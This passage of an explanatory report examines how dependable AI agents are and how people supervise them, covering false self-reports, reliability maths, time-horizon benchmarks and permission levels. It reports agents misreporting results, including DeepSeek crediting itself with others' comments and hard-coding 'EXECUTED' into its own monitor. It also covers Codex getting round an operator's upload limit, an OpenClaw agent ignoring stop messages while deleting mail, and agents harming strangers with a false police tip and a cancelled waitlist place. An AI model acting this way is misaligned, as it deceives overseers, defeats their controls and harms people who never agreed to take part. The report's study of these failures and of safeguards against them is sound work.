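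Bob's record as a checker of other agents is just as unclear. On 21 March, Renze claimed to have reviewed 47 agent codebases in three months. About half an hour later, Renze posted that none of Bob's first 28 bids for paid checking work on the marketplace Toku had led to a sale. The post lists "built for 50+ agent systems" among the sales lines Bob had tried. Two days later, the line had become a claim of experience, "Based on 50+ agent verifications", accompanied by a mention of a client who had lost a $50,000 pilot project. Bob may have reviewed public code or found clients elsewhere, but Renze names none of them.

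### A check that passed everything

Bob also built a 12-step procedure to check the crew's work. Renze reports in *12-Step Verification Pipeline. Caught Zero Real Errors* that it ran for two weeks, passed everything and caught no real errors. The work's problems came from misunderstood requests, and the procedure didn't check whether the crew had understood what was asked.

Bob replaced the 12 steps with three questions. Did the crew understand the request? Is this the simplest thing that could work? Can the crew explain why it didn't choose the alternatives? By Renze's count, the new check caught four misunderstandings in its first week, two cases of work growing beyond the request in its second, and nothing in its third.

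Renze credits the third week's count of zero to better work. But the old procedure had also caught nothing, and Renze rightly took that as a sign that it was useless. A count of zero could mean either that the work was better or that the check didn't work. Bob could have found out which by adding known mistakes to the work and counting how many the check caught, much as it tested its alert by stopping a program on purpose.

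### The figures Rogue Agents removed

Rogue Agents, the project with an AI chief executive called Morpheus, published invented results on its own website. The first version listed 847 members, nine working agents and $4,720 in monthly revenue, although the project had no members and no revenue. It also listed 2.3 million video views, a 34% conversion rate and three testimonials from people who did not exist.

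In Rogue Agents' *Building in public with AI agents* (2026), Morpheus explains that an agent filled the page with placeholders that looked like proof, and that they went live because no person caught them. This resembles o3's habit, but it didn't depend on forgetting what the placeholders were, because they went straight to readers, who had no way of knowing.

The project removed the figures on 11 October. Its agents must now write placeholders that nobody could mistake for facts, such as "[NEEDS REAL FIGURE]", and search for them before publishing. This rule is better than telling an agent to be honest, because a text search can enforce it. The search won't catch an invented number that isn't marked as a placeholder, so the project also requires a source for every figure.

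Three days later, the project tested its sign-up page as a visitor would and found that the welcome email never arrived. The agents had written the email and set it up, but the email provider had not yet enabled that kind of message for the account. A separate fault then stopped the site from saving any sign-ups from 18 to 20 October. Even an honestly reported count of zero members for those days could have meant that nobody was interested or that the site had lost the sign-ups.

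### Newer models, and a case from September 2026

Tekofsky found the Village's agents of late 2025 more truthful than those from early in the year, which often fabricated information within minutes or hours. Tekofsky also reports that o3 regularly hallucinated having resources such as a phone or a budget, while GPT-5.2 had not done so by the end of 2025.

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were recent models when they wrote some of the worst emails about Heifer, so newer models were not always more truthful. The ban on unsolicited email also removed the activity in which the agents had fabricated the most. Tekofsky doesn't give a rate of false statements for each model, and the Village runs only one copy of most models.

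DeepSeek-V3.2, which joined the Village in late 2025, was still giving false reports in September 2026. It was trying to build relationships outside the Village and gave itself points for them. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* quotes one of its reports: "Relationship quality at 84.25 points (210.625% enhanced)". 84.25 is 210.625% of 40, so if the starting score was 40, the increase was 110.625%. The score had no outside measurement behind it, so the decimals are false precision. Other agents repeatedly warned DeepSeek against scoring relationships, and it apologised but continued to do so.

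The Stochastic Parrot's *An AI Agent's Outreach Score Went From 35 to 98* (2026) compares DeepSeek's reports with its logs and with GitHub's public pages. DeepSeek's task was to post technical comments for the maintainers of three open-source projects. On 17 September, its score rose from 35 to 98.2 out of 100 in under four hours, but its logs show no replies from outsiders during that time. DeepSeek had given itself credit for seven comments by two other accounts, all posted at least nine hours before its own comment.

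The day before, DeepSeek had reported posting to ForwardDiff.jl, one of the three projects. The script it ran printed "EXECUTING NOW" but never contacted GitHub. A second program, meant to monitor the work, would have displayed "EXECUTED" whatever happened, because DeepSeek had written that word into the code. An agent that later reads this output finds what looks like independent confirmation, although it wrote the text itself.

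The logs also contain links to three comments that DeepSeek apparently did post, but GitHub now returns an error for all three. Somebody may have deleted them, so the errors don't prove that DeepSeek never posted them. The Stochastic Parrot is itself run largely by AI, so its findings also need checking against the Village's logs. The case shows that one model from 2025 still had the problem, but it is little evidence about models released since.

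DeepSeek later lowered its score to about 30, but agents can also be wrong when they correct themselves. *The best lack all conviction* describes a Claude Opus agent in the Village that checked whether it had replied to a comment on its Substack blog. It clicked on an icon that showed one reply, and Substack opened an empty form for a new one. The agent concluded that its reply did not exist and called its earlier report "a confirmed hallucination".

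## From one impressive result to dependable work

Even when an agent's report is accurate, it shows only that the agent did the job once. Someone who wants to hand the job over needs to know how often it will go right. A single demonstration can't reveal a small error rate, which can matter a great deal over months of work.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a job has n steps, all of them must succeed, and each one succeeds with probability p whatever happened before it. The chance that the whole job succeeds is:

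P(whole job) = pⁿ

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. Over ten steps the chances are 90% and 99%, so a short demonstration would usually not show which agent is more reliable. A hundred steps is not many, since the AI Village's agents take 40 actions between memory updates.

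The formula doesn't fit real agents exactly, partly because they can repair mistakes. If the 99% agent notices and fixes nine in ten of its errors, only 0.1% of its steps stay wrong, and its chance of finishing the job rises from 37% to 90%. Good tests can therefore help as much as a far more accurate model. But someone or something has to notice the error, and Osmani warns that models tend to grade their own work too generously. An agent is even less likely to repair an error it has saved to memory as a fact.

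Errors can also occur together. An agent might get all 100 steps right in 99 runs out of 100, but misread its instructions in the remaining run and get every step wrong. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole job, although the formula gives 37%.

### One success in five tries, or five in five

When an agent tries the same job k times, there are two quite different ways to count success:

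At least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Success in all k tries = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will succeed at least once in five tries 99.97% of the time, but will succeed in all five only 33% of the time. A demonstration shows only that at least one try worked, because the person giving it can keep the best attempt. An employer who gives an agent the same job every week needs it to succeed each time.

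Some employers can get by with one success in five. If a program can check the result, for example by running tests on a piece of code, the employer can run the agent five times and keep an attempt that passes. The employer has to pay for all five runs, and the result is only as good as the tests. This approach doesn't help with work that takes effect immediately, such as emailing a charity, because the Village's agents could not take back a false email once they had sent it.

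These formulas also assume that the tries are independent, and they often aren't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent running on GPT-5, a model from August 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

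If the agent succeeds half the time on the tasks where results vary, its average success rate is 50%. The table compares this agent with an imaginary one that has a 50% chance of success on every task.

| | 50% chance on every task | METR's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in five tries | 97% | 66% |
| Success in all five tries | 3% | 34% |

METR's pattern is better for an employer. Retrying a failed task helps less, but the employer can safely hand over about a third of the tasks if they can work out which ones. The "every time" group may be a little smaller than it looks, because METR normally runs an agent six times on each task, and an agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task would pass all six runs 53% of the time.

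Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, showed a similar gap on longer tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) discusses its results on 19 software tasks that would each take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them (74%) at least some of the time, but only four (21%) reliably.

### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR summarises an agent's ability as a *time horizon*. It tests the agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it also pays skilled people to do the same work and times them. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes people. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. Neither figure measures how long an agent can run unattended.

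GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. If the agent were equally likely to fail in any minute of any task, its 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes, or 32% of its 50% horizon (log 0.8 / log 0.5). The measured figure is much shorter, which fits METR's finding that GPT-5 failed some tasks every time. An employer therefore can't raise the success rate from 50% to 80% just by choosing slightly shorter jobs.

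METR's curve has roughly this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply that b is about 0.81, so the curve predicts 90% success on tasks of about nine minutes and 99% on tasks of about half a minute.

The 99% prediction is not very reliable. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Checking an agent's reliability at a particular job also takes many trials. To be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 99% of the time, an employer would have to see 299 successes in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Few of the public agents have done any single job that many times in front of an independent observer.

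By late 2026 the horizons were far longer. METR released new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate for the week-long tasks, but METR's headline figures are usually for 50%. If this one is too, and if the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is still what it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon would be about seven hours. This is a rough guess, though METR says the two horizons have followed very similar trends.

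The progress is real, but the exact time horizons are uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model had solved so much of the test suite that few tasks were left to measure it with. In May, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite has longer tasks, but for most of them METR has only estimated how long a person would need.

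*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and shows also that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Between two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A buyer therefore has reason to doubt that a model with twice the time horizon is twice as dependable.

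### From test tasks to a company's own work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

OpenAI's reports on its own agents show why the wording of a claim matters. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published success rates two months later, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. The two claims are compatible because the September one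 is about what the system can do with a person directing it, while the November figure is how often the agents succeed alone.

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. If each task succeeds or fails independently at those rates, five training-run checks would all succeed only 31% of the time. Five complex coding tasks would include at least one success 76% of the time, so someone could give a good demonstration of the work the agents are worst at.

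Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart badly overstates what agents do in practice. Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google to estimate the longest real tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam's extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

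The gap is too large to ignore, but the comparison is imperfect. The longer figures are extrapolated from the models' scores on a general capability index, not measured by METR. Naam also discusses the objection that employees may give agents tasks nobody could do. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any length. A low 80% horizon can therefore result as much from impossible tasks as from the agent's limitations.

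An employer will still send some impossible requests, so a dependable agent needs to recognise them and say so. Inventing a result instead, as several agents did in the studies of false reports, makes an otherwise harmless failure damaging.

Tests that use people's actual work as the standard agree with Naam's figures. Faisal reports that, for its November update, METR asked models to design evaluations that it could use in its own research, and its staff found none of the designs good enough. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which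 have the highest scores on Epoch's index of capability.

### Ten weeks of research by one agent

Field trials can show failures that a test lasting a few hours can't. Safdar and Saadeldin, two researchers at University College Dublin, gave one agent about ten weeks to improve an unusual design for an image-recognition network (*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, 2026). For each experiment, the agent proposed one change, wrote it down with its reasons, edited the code or settings, and submitted a training job. It kept the change if accuracy improved and otherwise went back to the previous best version.

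The agent ran roughly a hundred experiments, which took about 150 training jobs and 2,400 hours of processor time. Safdar and Saadeldin list nine human interventions. The table shows them by stage, with the share of the agent's ideas that improved the network.

| Stage | Ideas that helped | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images), no access to papers | 36% | Wrote the brief; told the agent to stop checking the job queue itself |
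| CIFAR-10, with access to papers | 38% | Gave it the papers and let it change the code, not just the settings |
| CIFAR-100 (more categories) | 32% | Enlarged the problem and told it to re-tune; pointed out a plateau; made it reread its whole log each session |
| ImageNet (a large, standard image set) | 12% | Asked for bolder ideas and listed five examples; changed the benchmark; ended the run |

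A success rate of 36% is respectable for research, where most ideas fail, though it would be terrible for an agent that answers customers' emails. Failed ideas also did little harm, because the workflow let the agent undo them. The agent's faults were in how it ran its jobs. About 20 of the 150 jobs ended within five minutes, some because the agent had set them up wrongly. It sometimes mistook waiting jobs for running ones, and it tried to run training on a shared computer where this was forbidden. Safdar and Saadeldin could fix each problem only after it appeared, usually by editing the instructions.

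The researchers describe the table of nine interventions as complete, but it has only one entry for a reliability repair. They also say that they rewrote the instructions whenever the agent's behaviour drifted, so they probably made more than nine edits. Some interventions also mattered more than others. The agent had ignored several directions suggested in the brief, but when the researchers later listed five examples, its next set of ideas included adaptations of all five.

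The accuracy figures show how misleading an early result can be, since multiplying the first day's gain by seventy would have greatly overestimated the total. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%, and about 80% of that gain came from the agent's first idea, which was to add a standard component that the starting design lacked. A later stretch of 29 ideas produced six improvements averaging 0.17 percentage points each. On ImageNet, 18 ideas raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%.

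The agent also kept pursuing one kind of idea after that idea had stopped helping. Near the end, it repeatedly recognised this in its notes and once reminded itself to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another small variation on the same design. Each experiment was competent, so a count of failed steps would have missed the problem. The pⁿ formula would miss it too, because it covers plans carried out badly, and this agent mostly carried out its plan well but kept to it for too long.

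Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of this to their own rule, because keeping only changes that help immediately pushes any agent towards small, safe steps. The agent escaped its first plateau when it got access to papers, permission to change the code and a request for new mechanisms all at once, so the study can't separate their effects. The study also covers only one run of one agent on one problem, and Safdar and Saadeldin say they don't know how much the result would vary.

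### A vending business and seven startups

Running a business is a harder test in some ways, because customers and suppliers don't wait for an agent to undo a mistake. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a real vending business in an office for a month. It managed the stock, set prices and dealt with suppliers. According to Osmani, it "failed in informative ways", and a second phase went much better. Osmani adds that the project was meant to reveal what goes wrong when an agent has to stay coherent for weeks, not to make a profit.

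A shop is a good setting for testing whether an agent is dependable, because stock and cash provide a record that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. In a month, the agent orders products and sets prices many times, but it runs a shop only once, so the month provides much more evidence about those tasks than about running a shop. A better second phase is encouraging, but it adds only one more try at running a shop.

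Joske Vermeulen's *What Breaks When You Let AI Agents Run Unsupervised for 4 Days* describes the first four days of a planned 12-week contest between seven coding agents running side by side. Each agent got $100 to build a startup, and it chose the idea, wrote the code and looked for users. Vermeulen handled the infrastructure and gave each agent up to an hour of help a week, which it had to request by creating a file with a particular name.

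Small mistakes with files caused much of the damage. The agent running on Kimi saved its work in a subfolder, so its next session found no progress file and assumed it was the first day. It invented and built a different startup, and after 14 sessions it still had not found the original, which worked. DeepSeek's agent listed the passwords and keys it needed in a file, but under its standing instructions, the existence of that file meant the site was broken. It then began each of 24 sessions by trying to repair a fault that didn't exist. Meanwhile, a real fault made every page return an error, but the automatic check passed because it tested only whether the site had been built.

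The simple formula leaves out these clustered errors. Kimi's agent lost all the work it had done through one wrong choice, not through a slightly higher error rate than the others at each step. It then worked competently on the wrong project.

The agents also differed in whether they asked for help. Claude's agent used 55 of its 60 minutes of help and got a domain, a database, payments and email. Gemini's agent never filed a request in 27 sessions. It wrote that it needed database credentials, but it put the note in the file meant for Vermeulen's replies. In the same period it published 235 blog posts, nearly all about local search rankings for different industries. GLM's agent asked for three things on the first day, built five calculators and had 12 users.

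GLM's agent looks like the early leader, but it was the only one with traffic data, because it had asked for an analytics tool. Some of the others may have had visitors that nobody counted. The contest also had only one agent per model, so it can't show whether GLM is better suited to this work or was lucky. Kimi's agent might have done well if it had chosen a different folder.

The behaviour of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is the hardest to score. Vermeulen told it to stop uploading its code after every change, because each upload used up part of a daily limit that all the agents shared. Codex switched to another command with the same effect. Vermeulen let this continue because the agent could now see its live site after each change and had built the most polished product of the seven. Codex would benefit from this in a ranking by product quality, but an employer who had set the limit for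 a good reason would see that the agent had followed the wording of the rule while defeating its purpose.

### Why famous agents say little about the success rate

Vermeulen named the seven agents before anyone knew how they would do, so the ones that failed are still in the record. Most public agents attract attention after they succeed. Felix, for example, became well known because it made money, and people then asked how it worked. An agent that earns nothing and stops after two weeks usually leaves at most an empty website.

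The formula for at least one success in k tries also applies when k is the number of people who try. Suppose an agent business has a one in 1,000 chance of making a large sum. If 1,000 people each start one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If 5,000 people do, it is more than 99%, so a success story is almost certain even though each new owner's chance is still one in 1,000.

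Ten famous successes could come from 100 attempts, a 10% success rate, or from 10,000, a 0.1% success rate. Interviews about the ten successes would sound much the same in either case. Nobody appears to have counted how many people tried. Registrations on Moltbook can't replace that count, since one person could create a million accounts. The Village's census of agents can't either, because it requires recent activity and so leaves out agents that their owners have abandoned.

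Failures are also reported selectively. MJ Rathbun became famous for attacking a stranger, but that case doesn't show how often agents do this, just as Felix's doesn't show how often they make money. Joey and Tally reported no revenue, but both had a reason to keep writing because their posts were also advertisements. The most common outcome may be the one that attracts the least attention, an agent that does something mildly useful or nothing much until its owner stops paying for it.

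A trial that fixes its list of agents in advance avoids most of this bias if it reports how every agent ended. It also needs far more agents than anyone has entered so far. If all seven of Vermeulen's startups eventually failed, the result would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as 35% at the usual 95% confidence level.

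## Supervision: permissions, stopping, and people who never agreed to take part

An operator who doesn't know how often an agent will fail can still limit the damage each failure does. Operators usually decide in advance which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. This works only if that person answers, and operators often overlook strangers, who may have to deal with an agent they never asked to hear from.

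### Two sets of permission levels

Bob Renze's first permissions were very tight. The operator had to type an approval in Slack, a workplace chat app, for every scheduled job, file edit and code upload. Bob reports that a ten-minute job took two hours because the operator was in a meeting when Bob needed to install a package. In February 2026, Bob tried the opposite arrangement, in which it could run anything inside its own workspace without asking. Jobs that had taken hours finished in minutes. Then a script with a faulty file path deleted a directory of work logs, which took two days to reconstruct.

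By the end of March, Bob had four permission levels. Grove, an agent that researches and writes for a website about AI tools, also has four. Its owner, Rob Nugen, runs it on a spare laptop, and a timer wakes it every five minutes, according to *Meet Carrie, My Quiet Librarian Agent* (Claude, 2026), a page by Nugen's AI assistant.

| Level | Bob Renze | Grove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read anything in its workspace | "Go for it": research, write, commit code |
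| 2 | Write in set folders where mistakes are recoverable | "Log it": publish on the project's own website |
| 3 | Ask before destroying anything or editing live settings | "Tell me": spend money, create accounts, touch Nugen's other sites |
| 4 | Leave system changes, such as firewall rules, to a person | "Ask me first": go live, take payments, legal matters |

Bob's levels depend on what an action could do to the computer, while Grove's depend more on what it could do to Nugen's money and reputation. Bob's top level is stricter, because Bob can only suggest the command and a person has to run it. Grove's third level looks too loose, because "tell me" could mean that Nugen finds out only after the money is spent. Neither list has a level for contacting strangers, although a separate rule requires Bob to get approval before emailing outsiders.

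Nugen also gave Grove no administrator rights, no keys to other machines and no access to his existing projects. His assistant concludes that the worst Grove can do is "write a bad article or fill up disk space". That may be true for Nugen, but a bad article can harm the person it is about, as MJ Rathbun's did.

Limits that software enforces are more dependable than instructions. Carrie, another of Nugen's agents, reads his inbox every hour, creates to-do items and writes journal entries. The software gives it a fixed list of tools, so it can't edit code or publish a website, even if a message tells it to. Carrie's instructions also forbid bulk changes, such as marking every to-do item as done, but that rule works only while the model follows it.

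Bob also keeps a running risk score that rises with the time since its operator last responded, falls with each consecutive success, and depends on the time of day. Above a certain score, every action needs approval. Requiring more approval makes sense when nobody is around to fix a mistake. It is harder to justify relaxing the rules after a run of successes, since Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent had a good record on a small test inbox before it started clearing out the real one.

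### 1,148 tasks before a weekly review

An agent can do a lot of work before anyone looks at it. The supervision gap is the number of tasks it completes between reviews:

gap = tasks per day × days between reviews

At Renze's figure of 164 tasks a day, a weekly review comes after 1,148 tasks. If mistakes are spread evenly over the week, they stand for an average of three and a half days before the review.

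The rate is self-reported and conflicts with Renze's total of 454 tasks in about six months, or about 17 a week. A person could review 17 tasks in an afternoon but could hardly review 1,148 as carefully.

A reviewer who reads a small random sample of tasks can reasonably estimate the ordinary quality of the work, but will probably miss a single disaster. Suppose 11 of the 1,148 tasks, or about 1%, went wrong, and the reviewer reads 50 tasks at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the 11 is about 39%. If only one task did serious harm, the chance of finding it is 50 / 1,148, or 4.4%. The reviewer would do better to read every deletion and every message to a stranger, and to sample the rest.

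Daily reviews would cut the gap to 164 tasks. The total amount of reading would stay the same, but other agents would have less time to build on a mistake.

### Stop messages that didn't stop the agent

A person who sees a mistake as it happens still needs a way to stop the agent. Yue's agent had lost its instruction to wait for approval. Willison's *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026) reproduces the exchange that followed. Yue asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands to clear out old mail. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

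It is unclear whether the model read these messages and carried on, or whether the software held them back until it had finished. Such a delay could happen in a system like Bob, which does one task at a time and keeps new requests in a queue. Messages from people go ahead of automated jobs, but Renze says Bob still finishes what it has started. One Thursday, an urgent notice from the marketplace Toku arrived at 9:02, while Bob was on Moltbook. Bob finished there at 9:14, ran a health check, and answered the notice at 9:26. A request to stop that waited in the same queue could easily reach Bob too late.

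A dependable stop should therefore work even if the model ignores instructions. It should end the program that runs the model, or cancel the keys that give the agent access to email and other services. In the cloud, Tally's STOP file works only if the agent obeys it. The stop also has to work from wherever the operator is likely to be, which for a personal agent usually means from a phone. Operators can test this by stopping the agent in the middle of a harmless job. Yue had used a small inbox to test whether the agent would follow instructions, but apparently hadn't tested stopping it remotely.

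### Fourteen requests and no reply

Supervision can also fail because the supervisor is away. Fermi is the main agent in a group of eight that run on a schedule and keep their memory in files. Its operator, Ethan Kreloff, stopped responding for two months, according to his article *90 Autonomous Runs*, which Fermi wrote. Fermi asked for help 14 times, about once every four days, and stopped asking after it got no answer.

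Kreloff came back at run 88, apologised, and supplied what Fermi lacked, including publishing credentials and a way to take payments. Fermi published its first article in the same run and concluded that credentials had been the obstacle all along. That conclusion is too generous to Fermi, which also admits in the article that it had put off its most important goal, earning revenue, for 23 runs in a row. The account is self-reported, but outsiders can check much of it because Fermi's code and 85 of its journal entries are public.

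Fermi noted that "dead channels need acceptance, not optimization", and the article describes the agent as having adapted to full autonomy. Fermi was right that a fifteenth request would probably have achieved nothing. But an operator's silence is a bad reason for an agent to take on more freedom, because an absent operator can't notice or repair the agent's mistakes.

Bob's risk score has the opposite effect. Under that rule, two months of silence would probably have left Fermi needing approval for everything and doing nothing. A better arrangement would let an agent continue work that is easy to undo, require it to hold everything else for approval, and give it a second person to contact when the operator doesn't reply.

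### The email to Rob Pike

The AI Village's staff had told its agents to do random acts of kindness. On Christmas Day 2025, one of the agents, Claude Opus 4.5, emailed Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. Pike wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry (Willison, 2025, *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*).

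Willison reconstructed the event from the Village's logs. The agent reported finding Pike's address at 18:37 UTC and sending the email at 18:43, after several short sessions. It then confirmed that the email had gone out by checking that its sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. The sequence included no check on whether Pike would want the email. The agent had already sent thanks to two other language designers, Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, and was choosing a fourth person.

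The Village's earlier emails to charities and journalists had mostly contained false claims. The one to Pike was a thank-you note, with a notice that it came from an AI system. Willison argues that the staff's analysis of the earlier emails missed the point by concentrating on the errors, and that a person should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time. This is persuasive, because the email to Pike was unwelcome even though it was accurate and labeled as coming from an AI. Human approval might not have made it welcome either, but someone would have had to decide that it was worth sending.

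After the complaints, the staff instructed the agents in their prompt not to send unsolicited emails. Binksmith told Willison that they probably should have done this when the agents began emailing charities. The staff had written about those emails publicly on 21 November, 34 days before the email to Pike. Willison first thought disabling the agents' email accounts would be better than a prompt. He then accepted that some instruction was necessary, because agents with open access to the internet aren't limited to one account.

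The staff had protected outsiders before. Tekofsky reports that when the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed, the staff stepped in to keep the agents from unintentionally misleading participants about payment or ethics board approval. Unlike Pike, those participants had at least chosen to take part in something.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was working inside Anthropic, not as a public agent. Its job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model wrote "I may have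 information regarding this case" in the form.

Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Detecting and reporting it had taken 81 days. The police, who had not known about the tip, searched their records, found it marked as spam, and confirmed that the website had never forwarded it to them.

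Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for the murder investigation, but the tip did no damage because the website treated it as spam, not because Anthropic caught it in time. The police still had to find the record, and officials later met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). The department also pointed out that such cases involve grieving families.

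Choosing pages at random made the mistake more likely. A model looking for an example task may not distinguish a police form from a form on a shopping site, and nobody had excluded pages where a practice submission could do harm. A Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), reports that Anthropic thinks clearer limits on targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures in its report. Anthropic also noted that vague requests are common in real use, so it can't rely on clear instructions alone.

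*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic's immediate response was to cut off live web access for internal evaluations. For a test, this is a much stronger measure than an instruction, and little is lost if copies of web pages will do. Public agents can't be restricted this way because they work on the live internet.

A personal agent can also harm a stranger while trying to help its owner. In August 2026, Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent that, in what it called a test, had cancelled a real person's place on an Australian gym's waiting list. The cancellation moved the agent's user up from fourth to third.

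### Measures that help

Making actions reversible is probably the most useful measure, because it works even when nobody is watching. Bob may write freely only in folders that keep old versions or only allow new text to be added. In the ten-week image-recognition project, the ability to undo changes also made failed ideas easy to reverse. Even Yue's emails may have been recoverable. If the agent only moved them to Gmail's trash, Gmail would normally have kept them for 30 days.

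Nobody can take back an email once a stranger has read it, so an operator could have the agent save each message as a draft for a person to send or delete. Under this rule, Opus 4.5 could still have written a warm email to Pike, but somebody at the Village would have seen it before it was sent.

Operators also need an alert for work that doesn't happen. Five of Fermi's 90 runs left no journal entry, though a counter and the code history showed that they had taken place. Fermi kept noting the gaps without investigating them. It later wrote that a simple check for a journal after each run would have caught the problem at run 76 instead of run 81. Such a check should be a separate program that messages a person if it sees no sign of finished work by a certain time. Bob's six-hour silent failure shows why writing a warning to a file isn't enough. The alert must also reach somebody who is available,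 or it will go unanswered, as Fermi's 14 requests did.

Readable logs make reviews faster. The AI Village's logs are public, but Willison couldn't easily find the Pike email in the website's interface. He downloaded the data and had a coding agent reconstruct the sequence of events, which few recipients of an unwanted email could do.

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, tested an interface designed for this problem. AgentGUI shows each agent's actions, files and use of time in separate views, and a person can interrupt an agent mid-turn by sending a message. Eight participants answered questions about records of agents' work, such as what the agent had produced and where its time had gone. They used AgentGUI for one record and the standard dashboard of Hermes Agent for another.

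| | Hermes dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 145 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Correct answers | 80% | 93% |

The 38% saving in time is statistically significant (p = 0.023), and half the participants used AgentGUI first, so practice is unlikely to explain it. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because one score of 50% on the older dashboard lowered that dashboard's average. The sample was also small, at eight people from similar backgrounds. More importantly, the participants knew what to look for, and the quiz questions indicated where to find it. The study didn't test whether they would notice a problem that nobody had asked about, which a supervisor usually has to do.

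If a reviewer had one such question about each of 1,148 tasks, answering them all would take about 46 hours with the older dashboard and 29 hours with AgentGUI. Small routine tasks might go faster, but even with the 38% saving, one person would struggle to review them all every week.

Software can do part of the checking. AgentGUI includes an automated manager, a language model that breaks the task into criteria, looks for evidence that the agent has met each one, and sends it back to work if it hasn't. Zhao and colleagues had agents running on four small models extract information from 98 patient files and produce 15 documents, with 50 runs per model. A single audit raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for the model that gained the most, and from 92% to 98% for the largest model. The manager accounted for at most 1% of the total text processing. However, the scoring checked only whether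 the documents existed, not whether they were correct, and some of the gain may have come from having a second attempt. An audit like this could catch an agent that stops early, but these results give no evidence that it would catch one that emails a stranger.

Outsiders need a named person who can act on a complaint. The email to Pike identified the AI Village and linked to its site. By the next day, Willison had traced what happened, Binksmith had replied, and the agents had a new instruction. MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous, and the agent kept running for six days after its attack. Two cases can't prove that a name made the difference, but Pike's complaint could hardly have led to a new instruction so quickly if nobody had known whose agent it was.

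### The case for looser limits

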